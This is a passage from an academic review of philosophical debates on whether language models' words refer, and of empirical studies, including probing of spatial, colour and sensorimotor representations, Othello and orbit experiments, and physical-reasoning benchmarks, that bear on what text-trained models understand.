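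Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have to explain why people learn so much from chatbots. They say that readers treat the text as if a competent speaker had written it, and they call the result "ersatz" meaning. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot answers that a bat can, the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal because only that makes the answer relevant and true. In their view, there is no fact about what "bat" means in the answer. This is hard to accept, because a reader who took "bat" to mean the sports equipment would seem to have misread the answer, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to deny that the reader did.

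### Meaning without intentions of one's own

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) argues that a model's lack of thoughts about the world doesn't show that its words are meaningless. He recommends applying theories of how language gets its meaning rather than theories of how thoughts do. People usually speak a language that already exists, and he argues that a model's words can be meaningful because they also depend on an existing language.

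A photocopy of a book means what the book means, though the photocopier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention that Jessica Pepp, in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025), and others compare LLMs with copying devices. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop the comparison in detail, building on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that an LLM is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written. They call this view "bibliotechnism". It implies that a model's words have only derivative meaning, inherited from people who meant something by them.

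The obvious difficulty is that LLMs write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald approach it through two simpler programs. The first copies single words at random from human text. Each copied "Shakespeare" refers to Shakespeare, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole is an accident, like a sentence blown into the sand by the wind. The second takes a sentence that a person wrote and replaces the name in it with another. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which nobody had written before. That sentence is false, but it is meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

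Lederman and Mahowald propose that an LLM preserves intelligibility, and that this is enough for its new sentences to inherit meaning. If it learns from intelligible text, it produces intelligible text, and if it learned from gibberish, it would presumably produce gibberish. Preserving grammar alone would not be enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but nonsensical.

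Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an LLM responds only to statistical patterns. As with Nissani's ants, the same sentences would have produced the same model even if they had meant something different. But a photocopier would also have made the same copies whatever the text meant, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. The relevant difference is that a photocopier leaves the text unchanged, while an LLM takes it apart and recombines it. Whether the meaning survives depends on how well the process keeps the pieces in order, and LLMs do this well enough that people can usually understand the result.

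### Names that a model coins

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for their own defence. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Maximilien Robespierre. But probably nobody had ever called him that, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text.

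The problem is clearer when a model names things that did not exist before. For example, a model might draw a new picture out of text characters, name its parts and then use those names to describe it. Lederman and Mahowald assumed that models could do this and did not test how reliably they did. Models that write software now routinely do something similar when they name a new function and keep using the name correctly.

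To save the library comparison, someone would have to find human intentions elsewhere. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places to look.

| Whose intentions | How they might give the new name its reference | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| People who give feedback in training | They fit the model's words to human purposes | Models without feedback training can probably do the task as well |
| The model's creators | The maker of a thermometer intends every reading to stand for a temperature, even one nobody has thought of | If two teams built the same model for different purposes, its words might refer for only one team |
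| The person who writes the prompt | They intend the name to stand for whoever the facts describe | A prompt generated at random could lead to the same answer |
| The reader | They take the name to stand for Robespierre | They could interpret marks made by the wind in the same way |

They find the appeal to readers the most promising of the four, but think a simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This would predict how the model answers further questions, such as those about Starlight's profession or place of death. According to interpretationism, a theory associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. A falling apple has no desire to reach the ground, because gravity explains its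 fall just as simply and predicts more. A person buying coffee does want coffee, because an explanation in terms of cells would be far more complicated and hardly more accurate.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some chance of being true should become more confident that LLMs have intentions, though they don't claim that it is true. If interpretationism is true, premise 2 of the argument that outputs are meaningless is probably false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would not accept this, because they look for intentions in the concepts that cause speech, not in how well a hypothesis predicts speech.

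The example would also be weaker if GPT-4 had not chosen Robespierre before it began writing. It might have written a series of facts about the French Revolution that happened to fit him. The name would then refer to him only because of the description, and it would be harder to say that the model intended that reference.

### Referential profiles

The physicist Joo Yull Rhee thinks all these accounts treat reference too much like a single hook between a word and a thing. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) proposes that a word refers through a "referential profile", an organised set of ways to identify a thing, describe it, distinguish it from others and correct mistakes about it. The profile of "Paris" includes being the capital of France, containing the Louvre, and not being Paris, Texas. Two speakers may associate very different things with the city and still talk about it successfully,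 as long as their profiles overlap enough for them to correct each other.

Rhee argues that people's ways of dealing with Paris leave traces in language and that training turns these into numbers. When a model predicts the next token, it gives each candidate token v a score:

z_v = ⟨h, e_v⟩ + b_v

Here h is the vector the model computes from the context, e_v is a vector belonging to the candidate, and b_v is a constant. The model computes ⟨h, e_v⟩ by multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and adding up the results, so it is large when the vectors point in similar directions. After "Paris is the capital of", h should point towards the vector for "France". After a passage about cowboys, "Paris" should lead to a different h and so to different continuations.

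Training sharpens these distinctions because each step adjusts the scores of all the candidates at once. Suppose the model gives "France" a probability of 0.6 and "Texas" 0.1, and the next token is "France". Training then raises the score of "France" in proportion to 0.4, the gap between 0.6 and certainty, and lowers the score of "Texas" in proportion to 0.1. Over many sentences, this separates the contexts that belong to the two cities.

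As evidence, Rhee cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that was associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified the pattern, the model kept mentioning the bridge. The bridge's name reaches the model as several tokens, so the model must have combined them into something that works as a unit. The experiment also shows that this unit affects what the model writes.

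The experiment doesn't show whether the pattern is about the bridge or only about sentences that mention it. To decide that, Rhee has to rely on the history of the words, as Mandelkern and Linzen do, and therefore describes models' reference as derivative. The proposal is more useful for explaining how a model selects the right referent when many things share a name, the difficulty Hattiangadi and Schoubye raised about "Muhammad". It may also help with "Marion Starlight", because a conversation can build up a profile for a name the model has never encountered.

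### What each account implies

The accounts disagree about whether feedback makes a difference to a model that has learned only from text.

| Account | After pretraining on text | After feedback training as well |
|---|---|---|
| Externalism (Mandelkern and Linzen) | Words may refer, if the model counts as part of a community of speakers | The same, though a chatbot that converses normally has a better claim to count |
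| Teleosemantics (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | Some states may be about things, most plausibly in narrow areas such as board games | States that training kept because they helped to produce true answers are about the world |
| Direct grounding (Harnad) | Words mean nothing to the model | No change, because the model still can't recognise or handle anything |
| Intentions (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | Outputs have no literal meaning | No change, because the model still learns only which tokens to produce |
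| Derivative meaning (Lederman and Mahowald) | Words and new sentences inherit meaning from human text, but names that the model coins are hard to explain | The same, and feedback doesn't explain the coined names |
| Interpretationism | Words can refer in their own right if intentions are the best explanation of the model's behaviour | The same test applies |
| Referential profiles (Rhee) | Words can refer in a derivative way | The same, since the profiles come from human language |

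The grounding argument needs the extra premise that only perception and action can give a speaker's words their first connection to things. Only Harnad's account supplies this premise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also deny that models' words refer, but mainly because of how models process tokens. Models that learn from images convert the images into tokens too, so by Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasoning, a camera alone would not give a model's words meaning.

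## What do text-trained models represent about the world?

Some of the disagreement about reference is about what happens inside LLMs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, for example, assume that a model asked about New York University has learned only which tokens tend to occur together. Researchers can partly check such claims because they can record every number a model computes as it reads a name.

### Ways of looking inside

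The most common method is probing. As a model reads a word, each of its layers produces a new vector, called an activation. Researchers record one of these vectors, h, and fit a simple formula, the probe, that predicts a fact about the world from it. To predict a city's latitude, a linear probe multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds up the results:

predicted latitude = w · h + b

The researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit some cities, then test the probe on others. The usual score is R², where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average latitude, and a negative score is worse than that. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, from 2025, also uses nonlinear probes, which can follow curves. If these do much better than linear ones, the information is present but not in a simple linear form.

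Researchers also compare geometries and intervene on activations. Each method leaves something open.

| Method | What researchers do | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Fit a formula that predicts a fact from activations | The activations carry information about the fact | Whether the model uses that information |
| Comparing geometries | Measure how similar each pair of items is in the model and in the world, then correlate the two sets of similarities | The model arranges the items in a similar way | Whether the model uses the arrangement, and what ties it to the world |
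| Intervening | Change an activation and see how the output changes | The model uses what they changed | Whether the activation is about a thing or only about how people write about it |

### Colour

A text-only model has never seen a colour, and psychologists have measured how similar colours look to people, so colour makes a good test. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared how BERT and two similar models represent 18 common colour words with the words' positions in CIELAB, a colour space where distance corresponds to how different two colours look. Those positions came from 51 people who had named 330 colour samples. On a scale where 0 means no match and 1 a perfect match, BERT's best layer scored 0.26 when the words came from randomly chosen sentences. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled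 the colours.

So the match was real but weak, and BERT had only a small advantage over simpler systems. fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector and so has no layers to choose from, reached 0.23. Linear probes also did almost as well with fastText as with BERT, and even with simple statistics about which words occur near each colour word. People evidently use the names of similar colours in similar ways, so even crude methods can find many of these similarities in text. Many blind adults know that red is more like orange than like blue, and these patterns of word use may help explain how they learn it.

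In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick reported that a large language model given a few examples could map words for colours and directions to what they describe, much as Michael's octopus could once he came ashore.

### A map of the world

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map from Meta's Llama 2 models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models and trained linear probes on the resulting activations to predict latitude and longitude. With the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places not used to train the probe and 0.84 for the death years of historical figures, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

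Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that a probe could score well even if the model represented only which country each place was in, because the probe could learn the average coordinates of each country. They therefore trained probes with a whole country left out and tested them on that country. On an error measure where random guessing gives 0.5, the error for the largest model rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model represented space.

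Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, asked how much of the map was already present in word associations. He replaced Llama 2's activations with fixed vectors, which record the words that usually appear near a name. In the simplest version, he averaged the vectors of the words in each place's name. In another, each place had one vector based on its Wikipedia article and the links to it, so places with the same name had different vectors. He also tested Pythia, a smaller language model.

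| What the probe used | R² for latitude and longitude | Median error | Match with north–south order within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of fixed word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 |
| One fixed vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 and 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 |

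Even fixed vectors contain a rough map. Vectors for eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt", and vectors for western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", though none of these words states a location. R² also makes the maps look more detailed than they are, since guessing the average position of each place's country would score about 0.96. When Barenholtz trained probes without a whole continent, every probe did worse on that continent than guessing the average. With the Americas left out, Llama 2's median error in longitude was more than 150 degrees. This test was harsh because longitude is circular and a linear formula can't wrap around.

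Another of Barenholtz's results supports the idea of a map. He removed everything in Llama 2's activations that was predictable from the country alone and trained a new probe on what was left. The match with north–south order within countries rose to 0.55, and it was still 0.46 after he also removed what the fixed vectors could predict. So Llama 2 contains some geography that neither country names nor these simple associations account for, although richer word associations might. Barenholtz concludes only that probe scores can't show that language models have models of the world, not that they lack them. The largest model he tested was the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which is small by current standards.

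Spelling could also raise a probe's score, since a town whose name starts with "San" is unlikely to be in Norway. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates that spelling alone accounts for half to two-thirds of the raw scores for places in the world and the United States. It then measures how much of the gap between the spelling score and the highest possible score the probe closes. For example, if spelling alone gave an R² of 0.5 and the highest possible score were 1, a probe that scored 0.85 would close 70% of the gap. The actual figures were 63% to 77%, so much of the information in the activations goes beyond spelling. For New York City, the scores were too low to distinguish a map from clues in the names.

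These checks narrow the claim about maps, but they don't show that a model has learned nothing about places. If a model's associations put Madagascar near Mozambique, they reflect a fact about the world, because people write about neighbouring places in similar ways. A defender of conceptual roles would count this association as part of knowing what "Madagascar" means. A map would also let the model work out relations that nobody has written about, such as which of two obscure villages is further north. Barenholtz recommends testing places whose names suggest the wrong location, such as Paris, Texas.

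### Game boards and orbits

Researchers can write down a complete, correct model of a board game, which nobody can do for the world that a text describes. In the early 2020s, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of Othello moves without showing it a board. Probes could recover the positions of the pieces from the network's activations. When the researchers changed the activations to flip a piece, the network's predictions changed to match the new board. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone because it shows that the network used the information.

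In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) briefly trained networks on new tasks that depended only on the Othello board, then checked whether the networks treated two games alike when both led to the same board, and differently when the boards differed. A transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, that had already been trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. A transformer without that earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not helped. The networks trained on Othello tended to confuse boards that allowed the same legal moves. A network's reconstruction of a board could misplace pieces and still allow exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had apparently retained as much of the board as they needed to predict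 the next move, which may be less than the whole board.

Vafa and colleagues then trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around their suns. It predicted their positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. According to Newton, the force behind this motion depends on the masses of the planet and the sun and the distance r between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers trained the model further to predict these forces, then used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which omits distance. The same program found the correct law when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Mitchell and Krakauer had used astronomy to illustrate the difference between predicting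 well and understanding why, and this model predicted extremely well without learning the underlying law.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the original set-up had made Newton's law unnecessarily hard to find. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and even the tokens for neighbouring points began as unrelated symbols. Liu's group used ordinary numbers instead, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the model could see.

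| Positions the model could see | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The reason is fairly simple. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. A model given only two positions has to compute the bend, which depends on the force, but a model given a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Kepler did before Newton. The models that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions, so training for prediction did not favour learning the force.

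Liu and colleagues showed that a transformer can learn to represent gravitational force, but they did not show that it would apply Newton's law to new problems. Their evidence comes from probes, and every planet in their data orbited a sun of the same mass.

None of these networks learned from ordinary text. Newton's law appears many times in an LLM's training text, and the LLM can state it and calculate with it, so the orbit study doesn't show that LLMs fail to learn physics. But a text-only model has to infer much of everyday physics from descriptions of events, as the orbit model had to infer the force, and it could learn to predict the descriptions without learning the rules. This shortcut is less likely to work for an LLM, however, because the same rules govern the events described in stories, repair manuals and accident reports, so learning them would help it predict all of these texts.

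### Smelling a flower

Psychologists have asked thousands of people how strongly they experience what a word names through each sense and each part of the body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four models the same questions about roughly 4,400 words. Some questions were about smelling a flower, for example, or using the torso to interact with one. Others were not directly about a sense or a movement, such as how emotionally arousing a word was.

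The table shows on how many of these features each model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another.

| Model | Trained on images too? | Other features (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The grounding argument predicts exactly this pattern, and the two text-only models did not reach the human level on any sensory or motor feature. The pattern also fits a 2023 paper by Li, Xu and colleagues, *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?*, in which a text-only model with 175 billion parameters did no better than chance at judging which of two objects was heavier. Xu and colleagues also found that models trained on images were closer to people on vision-related features. But Gemini's zeros show that training on images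 is not enough by itself, and GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than image training.

Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see such comparisons as a way to separate what people learn from language from what they learn through the senses. A match between model and human ratings is easier to interpret than a mismatch. If a text-only model gives human-like ratings, the information must be available in text. If it doesn't, the information may be missing from text, the model may have failed to learn it, or the model may be poor at expressing it as a number from 0 to 5.

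A later experiment suggests that poor use of the scale explains much of the gap. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on a separate set. The match between the model's arrangement of the test words and the human one rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the match for English words to 0.58, though the Dutch ratings covered only the senses and the test also included movements. Ratings for a few thousand words could hardly have taught the model from scratch how all the others were related. The model must already have represented much of this, and the training taught it to express it as numbers.

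This evidence has limits. Training on the same kind of information as questions and answers barely improved the ratings, so what the model learned depended heavily on the task. GPT-4o-mini was also trained on images, so some of what it learned may not have come from text. And a model that rates "shouter" correctly for hearing and mouth movements represents a fact about people's experience without having had that experience, which Chalmers would call a structural grasp.

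### What comes to mind with "justice"

People often explain even abstract words through experience. The word "art" may bring to mind a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) repeated a psychological study in which people listed whatever came to mind for abstract nouns. They gave 293 such nouns to 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, and verbal association. Models listed far more verbal associations than people did and far fewer inner states.

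The researchers then checked whether a model drew on the same categories as people for the same words. The best correlation was 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models did not reliably do better, and models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. A second study with different words and categories gave similar results.

The figure of 0.97 probably overstates the gap, because it compares the averages of two groups of people, while each model answered ten times. One person who made ten lists for every word would probably also fall well short of a group's average. People also differ in what they mean by common nouns. Xie and Alanwar cite research that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people. Training on text plausibly explains why all the models lean towards verbal association,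 which differences between people don't explain.

The models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them directly how strongly 751 nouns were related to 14 aspects of experience, such as colour, emotion and social life. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, not far below the estimated human ceiling of 0.89, and larger models did better on this task. The models evidently represent the connection between certain words and emotion, but their answers leave it out unless someone asks. This may partly reflect style, since a helpful assistant may treat a request for properties as a request for a definition.

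To see whether this knowledge had a counterpart inside the models, the researchers examined two small versions of Google's Gemma 3. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into many patterns. For most aspects of experience, the best pattern correlated with human ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8, sometimes better than the model's own ratings did. Amplifying a pattern linked to social life made the model list more social properties. The models therefore contained some human-like structure but made little use of it when they answered freely.

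Such a pattern may still track vocabulary rather than emotion or social life. Barenholtz tested his fixed word vectors on short stories that each conveyed one of 12 emotions without naming it. Averaging the vectors of the words in each story identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Shared vocabulary may explain this result, because stories about grief have many words in common even if none of them is "grief".

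### Grounding, or a copy of its shape?

Xie and Alanwar cite a finding that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways. This is probably because photographs and sentences come from the same world, so a system that learns either well has to learn some of that world's structure. However, in another study they cite, language models reproduced the boundaries between human categories but lost fine distinctions that people keep.

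A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that the model has copied the world's structure without any connection to the world. Llama 2's internal arrangement of places may roughly match the one on Earth, but by Newman's argument it could match other things too. Gurnee and Tegmark connected it to Earth by training their probes on thousands of true coordinates, and they suspect that the probes memorised how to convert the model's coordinates into human ones.

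But the need for a conversion can't settle the matter. Neuroscientists also have to learn a conversion to read a rat's location from its brain activity, and they don't conclude that the rat's brain contains only a shape. The rat's internal map is about its surroundings because the rat keeps correcting the map against them and uses it to find its way. A text-only model has much weaker versions of both connections. Places affect what people write, that text affects the model's activations in training, and the activations may affect what the model tells someone planning a trip. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this indirect route as a source of reference, but Harnad would not.

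*Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes a more empirical approach, comparing text-only models with grounded ones. If researchers find no difference between their representations, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for the question at hand. If they find one, data from people can show which model is more like a human mind. The sensory and motor ratings suggest differences, at least for some concepts. But this method can show only how closely a model resembles people, not what its internal states are about, because people can have the same beliefs and still refer to different things, as the Twin Earth example of "water" shows.

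A representation with the right structure may be enough for a model to follow an explanation, such as the one about the shelf. But a probe for "heavy" could succeed even if the model had learned only that "heavy" and "collapsed" tend to appear together, so researchers also have to change the situation and check whether the model's answer changes correctly.

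## Can models reason about everyday physics and use what they explain?

If explanations depend on naive physics and a text-trained model has none, the model should answer incorrectly whenever a question requires knowing how things fall, fit together or break. Researchers have tested this prediction by asking language models such questions.

### Early failures

Some early tests concerned affordances, the uses that an object's shape and material allow. A person could fan a fire with a map but not with a stone, though few people have read about doing either. In 2000 Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson found that people easily distinguished possible uses from impossible ones, while a program that compared words by the contexts in which they appeared did not. Cameron Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with newer language models. Only GPT-3 was sensitive to the difference, and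 its output accounted for about a third of the difference's effect on people's judgments.

In *PROST*, Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues (2021) asked models about more ordinary situations. In one question, a person drops a glass, a pillow, a coin and a pen from a balcony, and the model has to choose which is most likely to break. In another, someone throws a ball straight up, and the model has to say which way it is moving just after it reaches its highest point. The researchers produced 18,736 questions from 14 handwritten templates and lists of common objects. Guessing would score 25%. Among the models trained only to predict text and tested on every topic, the best scored 31.8%, and the smallest GPT-2 scored 23.6%.

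The models' answers also depended on details that shouldn't matter. Google's T5 was right 52.4% of the time when the correct object came first in the description, but only 1.9% when it came third. The accuracy of the largest GPT-2 changed by 30.6 points on average when a question asked for the opposite, such as the object least likely to break. Extra training on another set of practical questions, such as how to separate egg yolks, made one model worse at PROST. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues concluded that the models lacked the necessary experience, and predicted that even much more text would improve them only marginally.

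In *On Reality and the Limits of Language Data*, Collier, Liu and Shareghi (2022) tested models on naive physics with 320 yes-or-no questions, 20 for each of 16 relations. They dropped any question they found answered on the web. Sixty-one people with at least a master's degree answered the same questions and averaged 81%. The table shows scores out of 20 for five of the relations.

| Relation | Example | People's average | GPT-3 | ChatGPT |
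|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | Is coal shinier than aluminium foil? | 18.7 | 12 | 19 |
| Size | Is a country longer than a town? | 18.8 | 11 | 13 |
| Necessary quality | Must a rope be bendy? | 15.7 | 11 | 18 |
| Containment | Can a credit card be contained in a wool fibre? | 17.6 | 13 | 15 |
| Cause and effect | Will a snowflake cause a flood? | 18.0 | 18 | 19 |

GPT-3 scored little better than chance on size and intensity, the relations people found easiest. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, scored within the normal human range on every relation except size.

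ChatGPT was still a text-only model, so this result counts against the view that a model without physical experience would stay close to chance. It does not show whether more text alone is enough, because ChatGPT's training also included feedback from people. Collier and colleagues suspected that this feedback and a better choice of training text explained the improvement.

They also found evidence of a shortcut. GPT-3 and ChatGPT both answered yes to "Does a missing wheel stop a car from running?", which is correct, but also to "Does a car stop a missing wheel from running?" When the researchers swapped cause and effect, GPT-3 failed in 70% of cases and ChatGPT in half. Both models had the same problem with questions about whether one action is a type of another, but their answers stayed reliable for the other seven relations the researchers reversed. So some of the high scores on cause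 and effect came from associating two things without identifying which one affected the other.

### Easy questions for current models

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (November 2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that they considered easy for people. They started from questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong in four tries, and kept those on which a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, and Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that each family has one original and three variants with different wording, objects or layout.

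The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and across the variants. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

Part of this drop is arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each answer right and its errors are independent, its chance of getting four in a row right is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. All five models scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so the lower figure doesn't mean that they lacked the concept needed for one family in seven. The gap between the two measures was much larger in weaker models, at up to 80 points, so these models could often answer an easy question but not reliably.

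Only 16 of the 544 questions are about physical common sense, such as gravity and the fact that hidden objects still exist, and another 8 are about causes and hypothetical situations. A model could fail all 16 and still score 97% overall. But the top models got a perfect score with four tries, so they can't have failed any of these kinds of question completely. This is good evidence that they have the relevant knowledge, but weaker evidence that they always apply it.

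Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with these questions than with text and symbols. This makes sense if a model has misread the picture, because further reasoning starts from the wrong facts. A model that overlooks a bracket in a photograph will probably make the wrong prediction about the shelf, even if it understands how shelves are supported.

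Other visual tests from 2026 suggest that models often misread images. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), the best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 puzzles such as counting tangled loops, while three people averaged 96.1%. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that no model answered more than 27.5% of the counting questions correctly, though the models' overall scores had risen. Counting loops has little to do with support or falling, so these results are poor evidence about naive physics.

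*TuringSpace* (2026) comes closer, because it separates errors in reading a scene from errors in predicting what will happen in it. Three models attempted interactive puzzles in scenes with depth, and misreading the scene caused 57.1% of their failures. Even when the task was to rotate, fold or cut an object mentally, 35 of the 63 failures came from misreading the object. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of its 375 attempts, 56 fewer than Gemini 4 Argon, and better perception accounted for 39 of those 56. But all three models had equal difficulty predicting motion. Sceptics can draw a stronger argument from that finding than from the miscounted loops, because understanding how things move is central to naive physics.

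Models' results on text-only questions about space are mixed. *QSTRBench* (2026) tests whether models can reason with fixed sets of relations between places, times or regions. Some questions require the converse of a relation. For example, if the church is north of the bridge, the bridge is south of the church. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 answered all the questions on three of the sets correctly in each of three repeats, including those on compass directions. On a set with 22 relations between regions, 78% of its answers were right, but it got only 67% of the questions right all three times. That set makes finer distinctions than people normally make when they say that one thing is inside or touching another, so these errors are weak evidence about whether GPT-5.2 would understand that a book is in a box.

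### Calculations that take an expert a day

Models had become extremely good at theoretical physics while still making mistakes about coffee mugs. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in different areas of the field. The researchers estimated that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. In one, a fluid flows over a flat plate, and the model must find the width of the main disturbances in the flow just above the plate. The researchers asked for numerical answers that were hard to guess, so that grading would be reliable.

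| Model | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra cost less than $3 per problem on average. The one problem it failed asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved it either. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked, they found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

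A high score means less if a model has already seen the answers in training (contamination). The answers to these problems were not public, but some experts had used AI tools to work them out, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that some answers leaked. They also think the models have memorised much of the research literature, because on problems that required formulas from published papers, the models did almost as well without web search.

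To solve these problems, however, a model has to adapt a formula to a new case as well as remember it. On a four-dimensional problem, two of the weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found a paper on a similar problem in five dimensions and used its formulas unchanged. GPT-6 Astra made the necessary changes, which makes it hard to maintain that a model like GPT-6 Astra only rearranges the vocabulary of physics.

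The results are weaker evidence about naive physics, because specialists had already put the problems into technical terms. According to Chandra and colleagues, physicists also build theories, ask the right questions of them and turn those questions into calculations, and in their experience current models need human guidance with this. A listener who wants to know why a shelf fell also starts from a situation nobody has turned into equations. The leading models of 2026 also learned from images, so neither these results nor the scores on Humanity's First Exam can show that text alone is enough.

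### Explaining a concept and using it

A person who could solve those research problems would understand why the shelf collapsed. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) questions whether this kind of inference holds for models.

Mancoridis and colleagues first explain why exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haiku incorrectly. A teacher can therefore find the mistake with very few questions. They call a smallest set of questions that is enough to find such mistakes a keystone.

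They represent a person's interpretation of a concept as a function f, which sorts every possible example into right and wrong, and call the correct interpretation f*. If S is a keystone, any person whose answers match f* on everything in S must have the correct interpretation. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

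A model that can explain a concept but not use it has misunderstood the concept, even if it passes a test that would prove understanding in a person. An exam designed for people is a valid test of models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do.

To test whether models can use the concepts they explain, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to use the concepts by judging, producing and editing examples. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, then recognised that it did not.

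| Task | Failure rate after a correct definition | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 (1 = no better than guessing) | 0.47 to 0.66 |
| Producing an example | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.52 |

The models' score of 0.55 for judging examples means that they got about 28% of the answers wrong. Guessing would get half of these questions wrong, and the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. An error rate of 28% is still high for a system that has just given the correct definition.

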